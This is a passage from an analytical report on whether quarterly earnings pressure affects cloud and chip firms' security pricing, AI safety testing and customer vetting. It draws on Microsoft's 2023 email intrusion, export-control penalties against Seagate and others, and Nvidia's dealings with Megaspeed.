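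Outside researchers are in a weaker position than Microsoft's own teams. A university group that rents GPUs through Azure draws on the capacity left after Microsoft has supplied its own products and research. It also competes with companies willing to sign contracts that cover a chip's entire useful life. In July, Hood cited rising prices in the spot market, where customers rent or buy without a long contract, as a sign of the shortage. Researchers with short grants are likely to need that market.

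A cloud company could donate computing time for testing and independent research, but during a shortage it loses a sale for each hour it donates. In a glut, the donation would cost little more than electricity. The shortage therefore makes computing power for this work expensive, even though it also means the company loses little revenue by refusing a suspicious customer.

On its January, April and July calls, Microsoft did not say how much computing power it devotes to safety research, testing or outside researchers, or to research as a whole. The growth in research capacity it described could therefore mean more safety testing, or larger models that receive no more testing than before. To compare cloud companies, investors would need to know the share of its total capacity that each firm devotes to safety, measured in the same way.

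### What analysts asked

Analysts could ask for this information. The table, compiled for this report from the transcripts of those three Microsoft calls, counts each analyst once, by the main subject of their question. Another reader might classify a few questions differently.

| Main subject | January | April | July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, capital expenditure or the return on it | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
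| Security | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI safety, such as dangerous behaviour or misuse of models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other subjects, such as Copilot sales, pricing and OpenAI's contracts | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| All analysts | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |

Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked the only question about security, in July. New AI models had changed the field, and he asked what this meant for Microsoft's security business and for trust in the company. Nadella mainly described products, but also said that Microsoft had to change how it protects itself. Two analysts asked about OpenAI, but neither asked about the safety of its models. One asked whether OpenAI's orders would last, and the other asked about the financial effects of its new agreement with Microsoft.

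This count of analysts' questions suggests that the benefits of analyst coverage found in studies of injuries and pollution may not extend to AI safety. Analysts who never ask about model testing give managers little reason to expect more testing to help the share price. But three calls by one company are a small sample, and each analyst could ask only one question. Analysts may discuss security elsewhere, and executives sometimes raise it themselves. The count also cannot show that Microsoft neglected anything.

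Analysts ask how Microsoft divides its chips. In April, Karl Keirstead of UBS asked for a general framework for how the company splits them between its own products and outside customers. Hood gave no formula but said she expected the tension between the two to continue. In January, Weiss had asked about returns, and the answer included an estimate of the growth Azure gave up. If an analyst asked a similar question about safety testing, the company would have to either answer it or publicly decline to.

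## Official reviews and insider accounts: how cloud firms price security

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, had about seven months to question Microsoft about a 2023 intrusion into its cloud email, whereas analysts get one question per earnings call. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how one customer discovered the attack using records that Microsoft supplied only to those who paid extra.

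### How a paid log exposed the 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to produce tokens. A token is a digital pass that lets a user open a mailbox after logging in. With the key, the hackers could forge their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the email service meant it also worked for company and government accounts.

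Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic system to take over and no alert for keys that were too old. When the board finished its review, the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The State Department noticed the attack before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert that searched an activity log for unusual mailbox access. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium audit service, which the department had through its G5 government licence. G5 retails for nearly 60% more than the G3 licence, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

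The Commerce Department had no G5 licence. It learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the hackers first reached its data. Microsoft then switched on the premium logs, but they covered only new activity because Microsoft had not collected them before.

Free logs alone might not have exposed the attack sooner. The State Department had three years' experience of suspicious mailbox activity and enough skilled staff to write its own alerts. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail. Free logs would mainly have given the other victims a better record of what the hackers had done.

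The State Department's subscription also protected customers who had not paid for one. After the department's warning, Microsoft found the other 21 organisations and disabled the key. Customers are likely to buy too little of a product that also protects others. Suppose a log costs $100,000 and prevents expected losses of $80,000 for the buyer and $1 million for everyone else. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but a customer who considers only its own losses will not buy the log.

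### The board's findings and Microsoft's new charges

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, that its security culture was inadequate, and that it had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, replaced keys automatically where possible and recorded most of the tokens it issued, which makes forged tokens easier to reject.

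The board advised Microsoft to consider pausing new cloud features until security had improved substantially. It also called on cloud companies to stop charging for security logs, a practice not unique to Microsoft. Under its proposed minimum standard, providers would give customers a free record of all access to their business data and keep it for at least six months.

Microsoft had already changed its charges by then. In July 2023, eight days after disclosing the attack, it announced the changes below in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*.

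| | Standard service before | Standard service after | Premium service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of email access | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than 30 other types of log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Default storage period | 90 days | 180 days | Longer |
| Tools that help assess how far a breach spread | No | No | Yes |

The US cybersecurity agency CISA had discussed the logs with Microsoft for over a year, so the intrusion probably hastened the change but was not the only reason for it. Goldstein, a senior CISA official, argued in *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins* that charging for necessary logs was "a recipe for inadequate visibility".

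Even the new storage period would be too short for a slow investigation. Microsoft advised customers to check their records as far back as April 2021. In September 2023, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), a research firm, noted that customers with the cheaper commercial licence could look back only to June 2023, and those with the premium licence only to September 2022.

### A former employee's warnings

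In June 2024, ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist. Harris began to examine a Microsoft login product in 2016, while investigating a break-in at another company, and found a serious weakness. An attacker who had already entered a customer's own servers could forge tokens and move into its cloud accounts, leaving little trace.

Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off a feature that let staff open cloud programs without logging in a second time. The company's security response centre declined to act, arguing that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's servers. According to Harris, a product manager also objected that a public warning would alert hackers and that turning off the feature would disrupt federal employees, who had to log in with smart cards.

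Harris also recalled commercial objections that Microsoft could lose a share of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract if it angered the government, and that the change would remove an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to log in twice. According to Harris, the manager called the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

Outside security firms publicised the weakness in 2017 and 2019. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020, and four months later the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian state hackers had used the weakness to steal data from US agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed. It also developed a way to detect such attacks, but sold it as part of a paid add-on called Sentinel.

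Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that protecting customers was always its highest priority, and that its assessment of the weakness had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. The claim about consensus has some support, since CyberArk, the firm that published the weakness in 2017, said that other security researchers had been dismissive when it first told them.

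Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor of Microsoft, and the product manager did not respond to ProPublica. Three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining at the time, so it is unlikely that he invented the story later. But they learned the product team's position from Harris, so the evidence for the commercial motives comes mainly from one person.

Former staff of the response centre said that product managers' pay depended on releasing new features that brought in revenue, and one former employee said that fixing security bugs did not lead to promotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people rewarded in this way will neglect security. A private company that paid the same bonuses could have the same problem.

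### Quarterly targets or ordinary profit-seeking?

Neither case includes direct evidence that a quarterly target influenced a decision. The board wrote that Microsoft's culture should keep "financial or other go-to-market factors" from undermining security, but its findings on the company do not mention earnings forecasts. Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage, which suggests that managers were worried about reliability.

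Nick DiCola, one of Harris's former managers, told ProPublica that listed technology companies are "beholden to the share price". But he also said that product teams were racing to win cloud customers because customers "tend to buy that product forever". That is a long-term motive that extends well beyond the next quarter, even if a company neglects customers' security to win them.

Microsoft's later dealings with the government also look more like a long-term sales strategy. In 2021 it offered federal agencies the G5 security features free for up to a year, with consultants to install them. Former salespeople told ProPublica the company expected agencies to find it too difficult to switch afterwards. All the Defense Department customers that accepted later paid for the upgrade. Microsoft said its only aim was to meet an urgent government request and that it had no guarantee of future sales.

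Whatever its aim, Microsoft paid for the consultants upfront and could expect most of the revenue later. A short-sighted manager in Stein's model would instead charge too much today and lose future business. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered "We are a for-profit company" when a congressman asked in 2021 whether advanced security features were a profit centre.

Security pricing is most closely linked to quarterly results through revenue per user. On its July 2026 call, Microsoft said that premium products, including E5, the commercial equivalent of G5, had raised this figure. Moving a security feature from E5 to a cheaper licence gives customers less reason to upgrade and could slow growth that investors follow every quarter. Yet Microsoft moved the logs in 2023, and E5 was still adding to growth three years later. The free logs evidently did not destroy demand for E5, though they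 may have reduced it.

An inquiry into one company can establish what happened and which protections were missing. If it obtains budgets or internal messages, it may also reveal why managers made a decision. It cannot show how often other companies do the same, or what these managers would have done without quarterly reports. The board's comparison with other cloud companies helps a little. Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent also report quarterly but had protections that Microsoft lacked, so quarterly reporting alone cannot explain Microsoft's failures. A pattern of Microsoft delaying security work when it was about to miss a forecast would be stronger evidence that earnings pressure played a part.

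### The case for charging

Logs cost money to store, and many customers would never read them. A cloud company that had to include every security tool in its basic service might raise the price for everyone or develop fewer tools. Charging for security also gives managers a commercial reason to invest in it. Microsoft's annual security revenue passed $20 billion in January 2023, up from $10 billion two years earlier, according to Computing's *Microsoft Q2 earnings*.

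But this revenue does not guarantee that a company will invest in protections that customers don't buy separately. While Microsoft's security sales were doubling, the signing key from 2016 remained valid. Replacing it would have protected customers but given Microsoft no new product to sell.

A reputation for safety can also attract customers, which gives companies a reason to protect even those who buy only the basic service. Microsoft used security as one of its main selling points when it persuaded organisations to move to the cloud. After the board's review, Nadella told analysts that the company was putting security "before all other features and investments", according to Axios' *Microsoft beats earnings expectations amid cloud, AI growth* (2024). In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), Smith accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.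 The company also made security part of performance reviews.

Microsoft's share price rose 106% between the disclosure of the SolarWinds attack in December 2020 and June 2024, largely because of Azure and AI, and showed little sign of lasting damage to the company's reputation. The attack also helped to sell security upgrades. Microsoft's head of security for federal customers called it "a wakeup call" for agencies that had wrongly thought they were well protected. Customers who cannot easily leave a supplier may respond to a breach by buying more protection from it.

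### Paying to monitor AI agents

Security pricing now matters for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Microsoft's Agent 365, which lets companies monitor their agents and control what they can do, is part of E7, a suite that also includes E5 and the Copilot assistant. Customers had registered more than 50 million agents by October 2026, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

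Another Microsoft product, Perception, includes "Guardian" agents that watch other agents and try to stop unsafe actions before they happen. It was still in preview in October, but Microsoft had said in July that it expected to charge by usage. Revenue from GitHub Advanced Security, which finds and fixes flaws in software, including code written by AI, grew by more than 50% in a year. Some protections for AI systems are therefore already adding to revenue growth.

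Charging by use can discourage monitoring. If a company runs 1,000 agents and monitoring costs $2 per agent per day, watching all of them would cost $730,000 a year, while watching only the 100 that seem riskiest would cost $73,000. With a flat fee, the company would save nothing by leaving the other 900 unwatched. But small businesses may prefer to pay by use if they cannot afford a large subscription.

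Judging by the 2023 intrusion, a reasonable compromise would be to include basic records of what agents do in the standard service and charge extra for tools that analyse them. Customers can buy analysis after an incident, but the records must already exist. Microsoft adopted roughly this division for email when it made more logs free but kept some analysis tools in the premium service.

Filters that stop people from misusing an AI model are harder to sell as an extra than agent monitoring, because monitoring protects the customer's own systems, while a misuse filter mainly protects other people from the customer. A fraudster would not pay for one, and an honest customer would gain little from it. The provider would have to include the filter for everyone and either absorb the running cost or recover it through the basic price.

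In 2025, US agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT for an introductory price of $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica compared these deals to Microsoft's free security upgrades and warned that costs could rise once agencies depended on the products. Agencies that could not easily switch products would also find it harder to resist a later charge for safety features. Stock-market pressure cannot fully explain these offers, because OpenAI and xAI, unlike Google's parent, were private.

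### When suspending a customer costs money

A safety rule has little effect if a provider cannot afford to suspend a customer who breaks it. Long-term commitments can make suspension cheaper or more expensive, depending on the contract. Suppose a customer spends $100 million a year. Without a commitment, a one-month suspension would cost the provider about $8.3 million in revenue. If the customer has committed to three years and must keep paying while suspended for misuse, the provider loses no revenue immediately. If the contract instead lets the customer cancel when suspended, a suspension after one year could cost the provider the remaining $200 million.

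Volume discounts encourage customers to buy most of their computing power from one supplier. Each side then has more to lose from a suspension, as Microsoft and OpenAI do.

When a provider suspends a customer who pays by use, it immediately loses revenue, whereas a customer with an annual subscription has normally agreed to pay for the whole year. Microsoft is adding usage charges to its subscriptions, and the number of Copilot customers paying this way grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026. Earnings pressure could therefore make managers more reluctant to suspend customers near the end of a quarter.

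A provider can limit this problem by refusing to depend on a few large buyers. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported that Nadella told analysts in October 2025 that Microsoft had turned down some business that was too concentrated, and that he feels better the day after each refusal. His reasons were commercial, but a broader customer base would also make it easier to enforce safety rules. Three months later, OpenAI still accounted for a large share of Microsoft's contracted backlog.

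## Enforcement records: how chip and cloud firms vet customers

A cloud company can turn away a dangerous customer only if it knows who the customer is. Firms rarely publish details of their checks, but when a government investigates a sale, the resulting settlement or testimony may show what the seller knew and how much it earned.

### What vetting involves

A seller vets a customer by confirming its identity and ownership and checking whether it appears on official lists. The most important list in this industry is the US Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive controlled American technology without a licence. The seller must also judge whether the customer's stated plans for the product are plausible. For example, if a company orders thousands of chips but has no obvious business, the seller should find out who is paying for them and where they will go.

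A chip seller has to do most of its vetting before delivery, because it cannot take a chip back if the buyer resells it. A cloud company keeps the chips, can see how much computing power each customer uses, and can cut off access at any time. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) based their case for a vetting law partly on this difference. At the time, US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting advanced chips, and Chinese organisations could rent chips that US rules stopped them from buying. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, which they expected to drive customers away from US companies and push China towards its own suppliers. With vetting, the government could allow small jobs and stop large ones.

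The scheme is modeled on banking rules that require firms to verify their clients. The government would set a threshold of computing power, and cloud companies would keep records on customers above it, look for fraud and report any customers who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would build up the staff to run the scheme. The US would also encourage other countries to adopt similar rules, so that customers could not avoid the checks by renting abroad.

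Egan and Heim would define the threshold by the total number of operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours on its bills. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the customer could have performed at most 7.2 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold at which a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on a model's training. The government would have to revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

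A high threshold exempts most customers from the checks, but it also misses small-scale misuse. A criminal who rents ten servers to run a fraud would fall far below it.

Heim and colleagues later proposed a wider role for cloud companies, which would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those that break the rules. They concluded that providers could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer was training a large model, and how much computing power it had used. Providers cannot currently check which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Under the proposal, developers that own their data centres would have to follow the same rules, since they could otherwise escape oversight by using their own computing power.

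If regulators could see these usage records as they came in, the records would work more like real-time pollution monitoring than a factory's own annual report. Without that access, a company under earnings pressure would still decide what to pass on.

### Seagate's sales to Huawei

The best-documented case concerns hard disk drives, which data centres use for storage. Seagate, which is listed on Nasdaq, is one of three companies that make them. In August 2020 the US extended its restrictions on the Chinese technology company Huawei to cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Seagate's two rivals soon said publicly that they had stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced in September that it would continue.

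The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, reported in *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) that Seagate supplied Huawei with more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion between August 2020 and September 2021, in 429 separate violations. Seagate became Huawei's only source of drives, and Huawei agreed to give it priority over other suppliers. From January 2021, Seagate also extended Huawei more than $1 billion of credit, which allowed Huawei to buy more drives than it could otherwise have obtained. Seagate admitted the conduct as part of the settlement.

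Seagate misread the law. It knew who its customer was, so better identity checks would have made no difference. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, Seagate examined only the last stage of its manufacturing, while the rule covered the whole process. The rule was complicated, and the misreading may have been honest. But Seagate had good reason to ask the government before it shipped the drives, because one of its equipment suppliers had warned that it would need a licence if it used the supplier's equipment at any stage, and both rivals had already stopped selling to the customer.

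Seagate's sales to Huawei were large enough that stopping them could easily have turned a narrow earnings beat into a miss. The bureau said the fine was more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit from the sales, which implies a profit of less than $150 million, or up to $33 million a quarter. Seagate had roughly 240 million shares at the time, so the sales may have added as much as 14 cents a share to earnings each quarter.

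The credit also resembles the customer incentives in Graham and colleagues' survey, but the bureau did not mention earnings targets in its announcement. A company with patient owners might have welcomed a large customer that its competitors had abandoned.

### When a fine deters

The $300 million fine was the largest the bureau had ever imposed in a case of its own. Whether a fine of that size would stop another company depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an illegal sale earns a profit of G, the fine is F, and the chance of detection is p. A company that cares only about money will refuse the sale if the expected fine is larger than the profit:

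p × F > G, or p > G/F

If the fine is twice the profit, a company refuses the sale only when it thinks the chance of detection is above one in two. Seagate had announced its intentions publicly, so detection was very likely. A smuggler who uses front companies is much less likely to be caught. If regulators caught one such sale in five, the fine would have to be more than five times the profit to deter it.

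Seagate's agreement with the bureau also let it pay the fine over five years, at $15 million a quarter. The table uses a profit of $150 million and a discount rate of 10% a year to show how delay weakens the fine. The last row adds two years because the bureau announced the settlement about two years after the midpoint of the sales.

| Timing of the $300 million fine | Value when the sale takes place | Chance of detection needed to deter |
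|---|---|---|
| All at once, immediately after the sale | $300m | 50% |
| Quarterly instalments over five years, starting immediately | $236m | 64% |
| The same instalments, starting two years later | $195m | 77% |

Paying a settlement in instalments helps a company's cash flow more than its reported profit, because accounting rules normally require the company to deduct the whole settlement from profit once it expects to pay and can estimate the amount. A manager who fears one bad quarter therefore still has a reason to avoid a settlement, but only if they expect to be at the company when the charge is recorded. If managers think there is a 50% chance they will have left by then, and do not care what happens afterwards, a fine of twice the profit from a violation would deter them only if detection were certain.

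Besides the $300 million fine, Seagate had to accept several years of audits and a suspended order that could take away its export privileges if it broke the rules again within five years. That threat could matter more than the fine to a manufacturer that sells worldwide. US law also allowed the bureau to fine Seagate up to twice the value of the sales, or about $2.2 billion. A fine that large would have been enough to deter a company that expected only a 7% chance of detection.

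Simpson Thacher notes that early disclosure can significantly reduce a penalty. This gives companies a reason to search for their own violations, although a company that expects regulators to find nothing may prefer not to look.

Setting fines according to profit also leaves out the harm to other people. If a sale earns $10 million and causes $100 million of such harm, a fine that just cancels the expected profit removes the reason to make the sale deliberately, but does not give the company enough reason to spend money on avoiding such a sale by mistake. For that, the expected fine would have to match the harm.

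### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The Cadence case shows how a sales team can get around a company's vetting. Cadence Design Systems, a listed US maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to the US Justice Department, employees in China hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff. The head of sales there told colleagues to use an alias for the university in English and to write its real name only in Chinese characters.

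The case also shows that separating vetting from sales, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests, has a limit. Vetting staff who earn no commission can still approve the wrong customer if they depend on the sales team for information.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The fine was twice the value of the equipment, the legal maximum. If the company's profit was 30% of the sales value, a fine of that size would deter such sales as long as the chance of being caught was above 15%. The fine was smaller in dollars than Seagate's but a much stronger deterrent.

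Servers create another opportunity for smuggling because the chips reach the final buyer inside another manufacturer's machine. Prosecutors have brought charges over the alleged diversion of more than $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026). The alleged sum is more than twice the value of Seagate's sales to Huawei.

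### Two export rules in 2026

Two new US rules made vetting customers a condition of selling advanced chips. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials used to refuse almost all licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. They now consider applications case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

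The exporter must show that the sale would not delay orders from US customers. Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half its shipments to US customers. The buyer must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

Under this rule, an exporter cannot get favourable treatment without evidence of the buyer's checks, so vetting helps it make a sale. But the exporter supplies that evidence, and both companies want the deal to go ahead. An independent US laboratory must test a sample of the chips, but only to confirm their technical performance. The bureau promises to check relevant parts of the exporter's statements by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule would be stronger if independent auditors also had to test the buyer's vetting.

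The second rule deals with the gap that Egan and Heim identified. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power remotely did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In November 2026 the government narrowed that exemption. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the change was meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to avoid the limits on chip shipments.

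Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in, or owned from, China or certain other countries. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, which would cost about $5 million to rent for a quarter at the illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, so the rule covers many customers much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a job between sites.

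Reports differ on when the rule took effect. The 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already serving the customers in question, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said that the rule would take effect in 90 days.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | The bureau announces the rule |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect on publication |
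| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for existing services to obtain a licence |

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying US-owned customers. Hyperscalers should therefore face less paperwork than local AI clouds in those countries.

US export rules treat a supplier that deliberately avoids learning the facts as if it knew them, so it cannot protect itself simply by asking no questions. But investigators may find it hard to tell deliberate avoidance from weak vetting.

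### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said the company's checks on Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, had found no "red flags", even though Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review*, 2026). Singapore company records show that Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 and more than $294 million in 2024. Its assets grew about 90-fold over roughly the same period, to almost $3 billion (Associated Press in MPR News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026).

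A lack of revenue is weak evidence by itself, because honest AI clouds also buy chips with outside money before they earn anything. Unclear ownership is more serious, because the export rules depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. A seller that cannot identify the parent cannot be sure which rules apply.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in October 2025, a decision Teter supported after compliance staff raised concerns. Teter said he told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, "right away", while Huang recalled learning of it much later, EconoTimes reported. Nvidia's vetting was slow to find a problem, but the company acted about 13 months before the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 24 November 2026. *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the listing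 left out a clause that stops most listed companies from buying less advanced chips and memory.

US and Singaporean authorities are investigating the main allegation, that Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. Being on the Entity List does not prove the allegation, because the government needs only reasonable cause for concern to add a company. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal exports. In November 2026 it promised to cooperate and said it had hired a US law firm to conduct a census of its chips.

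A reliable census could show whether chips are missing, but not who had used the remaining chips remotely. Remote use was a separate legal question before the November rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains disputed claims about whether earlier rentals of this kind were lawful.

Huang's denial became narrower over two days. On 1 December, he wrote to House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. In his 3 December statement to the Senate, he said only that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so (Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). At the Senate hearing, he accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

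*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia. If officials warned the company about Megaspeed, its claim not to have known would be harder to defend. In its case against Seagate, the bureau similarly used a supplier's warning as evidence of what the company knew.

Huang also had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Employees may hesitate to reject a customer who is close to their chief executive, but whether the relationship influenced Nvidia's checks remains unproven. The board accepted Huang's resignation with effect from 11 November (secwatch.observer, *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO*, 2026) and reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation in its filing (Bot Mutiny, *Jensen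 Huang Resigns From Nvidia; 8-K Gives No Reason*, 2026).

While Huang was away, Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams began reporting directly to Colette Kress, according to *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026). Kress was then both interim chief executive and finance chief, so the vetting staff gained access to the top of the company, but their new boss was also responsible for its financial forecasts. On 17 November, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, which could give compliance staff a route around management. Directors' legal duties may give the committee's members a further reason to use that route. Nvidia has also created the post of chief compliance officer.

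### Arguments against wider vetting

Chip companies argue that they cannot control what happens after a sale. Huang (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to share information. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. The argument is reasonable when a buyer secretly resells chips through several intermediaries, but less persuasive for checks that a seller can make before a sale, such as finding out who owns a new company.

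Another objection is that strict checks could drive customers to foreign suppliers that vet them less. Huang wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, and Nvidia would benefit if it did, but the concern is also about safety. If a dangerous customer moves to a provider that does no vetting, the US company loses the sale and the public is no safer. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international agreement essential.

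Customers may also fear that a cloud company will pass their secrets to a government. Heim and colleagues respond that many checks would need only billing records and basic usage data, most of which providers already collect. Foreign governments may still dislike having an American company report on their use of computing power.

Vetting takes a larger share of revenue at small firms. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year would take 2% of revenue at an AI cloud with annual revenue of $100 million, but a negligible share at a hyperscaler. The threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme would limit the burden by exempting small jobs, but a small provider with one very large customer would still need the team.

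Export rules can also be hard to interpret. Simpson Thacher described many terms in the rule that Seagate broke as vague, and Morrison Foerster expects the method for adding up linked data centres to be a main subject of comments on the November rule. When rules are vague, the least careful company can gain business. Seagate took all of the Huawei business when its rivals obeyed the restrictions. Clearer rules and quick enforcement would protect careful firms from losing business to careless ones.

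### Whether quarterly targets played a part

The public accounts of these cases contain no direct evidence that a manager relaxed vetting to meet a quarterly target. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her accusation was about profit in general, which could also motivate a private company.

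Such pressure is unlikely at Nvidia. Its revenue in the year to January 2025 was $130.5 billion, so even if all of Megaspeed's $3 billion of assets were Nvidia chips bought that year, they would have made up only about 2% of revenue. Demand also exceeded supply, so Nvidia could probably have sold the chips to someone else. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carries a headline alleging more than $7 billion of Nvidia sales to China through Huang's ties to the former Megaspeed executive. If that is correct, the sales mattered more, but their effect on any one quarter depends on when they took place.

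Seagate fits the theory better. It gave Huawei more than $1 billion in credit to buy its products, which suggests that it wanted to increase demand, since a company with a waiting list has little reason to lend to customers. If so, refusing Huawei would have cost it revenue. But the sales continued for more than a year and came with a three-year agreement, which looks more like a plan to keep a valuable customer than a rush to improve one quarter's results.

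Investors may have influenced Nvidia's board more than its vetting of customers. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to reinstate Huang, even though Nvidia had just reported revenue and profit above expectations (Barua, in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee*). Six days later the board reversed that decision, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30%. President Trump and technology executives had also urged the board to bring Huang back, so the share price was only one possible reason. Still, a board that expects such a reaction will find it hard to remove a chief executive over a failure of oversight, even when quarterly results are good.

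Enforcement cases are a poor sample for measuring how often earnings pressure weakens vetting. They include only companies that investigators caught, and investigators can often establish that a firm broke the law without finding out why. Settlements also tend to leave out internal sales targets.

Investigators could collect better evidence with little extra work by recording, for each large order, when the customer applied, when compliance staff approved it, who overruled any objection and when the company booked the revenue. Faster approvals in the last two weeks of a quarter, especially when the company was close to missing its forecast, would be the clearest sign yet that quarterly pressure affects vetting. Seagate's 429 transactions would be a good place to start.

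## Comparing listed and private firms on release timing

Enforcement records rarely show why a company hurried, but comparing listed and private firms can help. If quarterly pressure causes rushed releases, listed firms should rush more often than private firms that face the same competitors. Developers of leading AI models offer the closest comparison because they sell similar products but only some belong to hyperscalers.

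Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were listed throughout the period covered. OpenAI was private, though ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) shows it had begun preparing to go public by June 2026. Anthropic was private until 19 November 2026, so the delay it announced eleven days later belongs with the listed cases.

### Google's launches and other listed firms

On 2 February 2023, Alphabet reported quarterly earnings 13 cents a share below the consensus forecast. Four days later, Google announced its Bard chatbot, a day before Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and on 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Bloomberg later reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled staff who thought Bard was not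 ready. Google replied that it was still investing in its responsible-AI teams.

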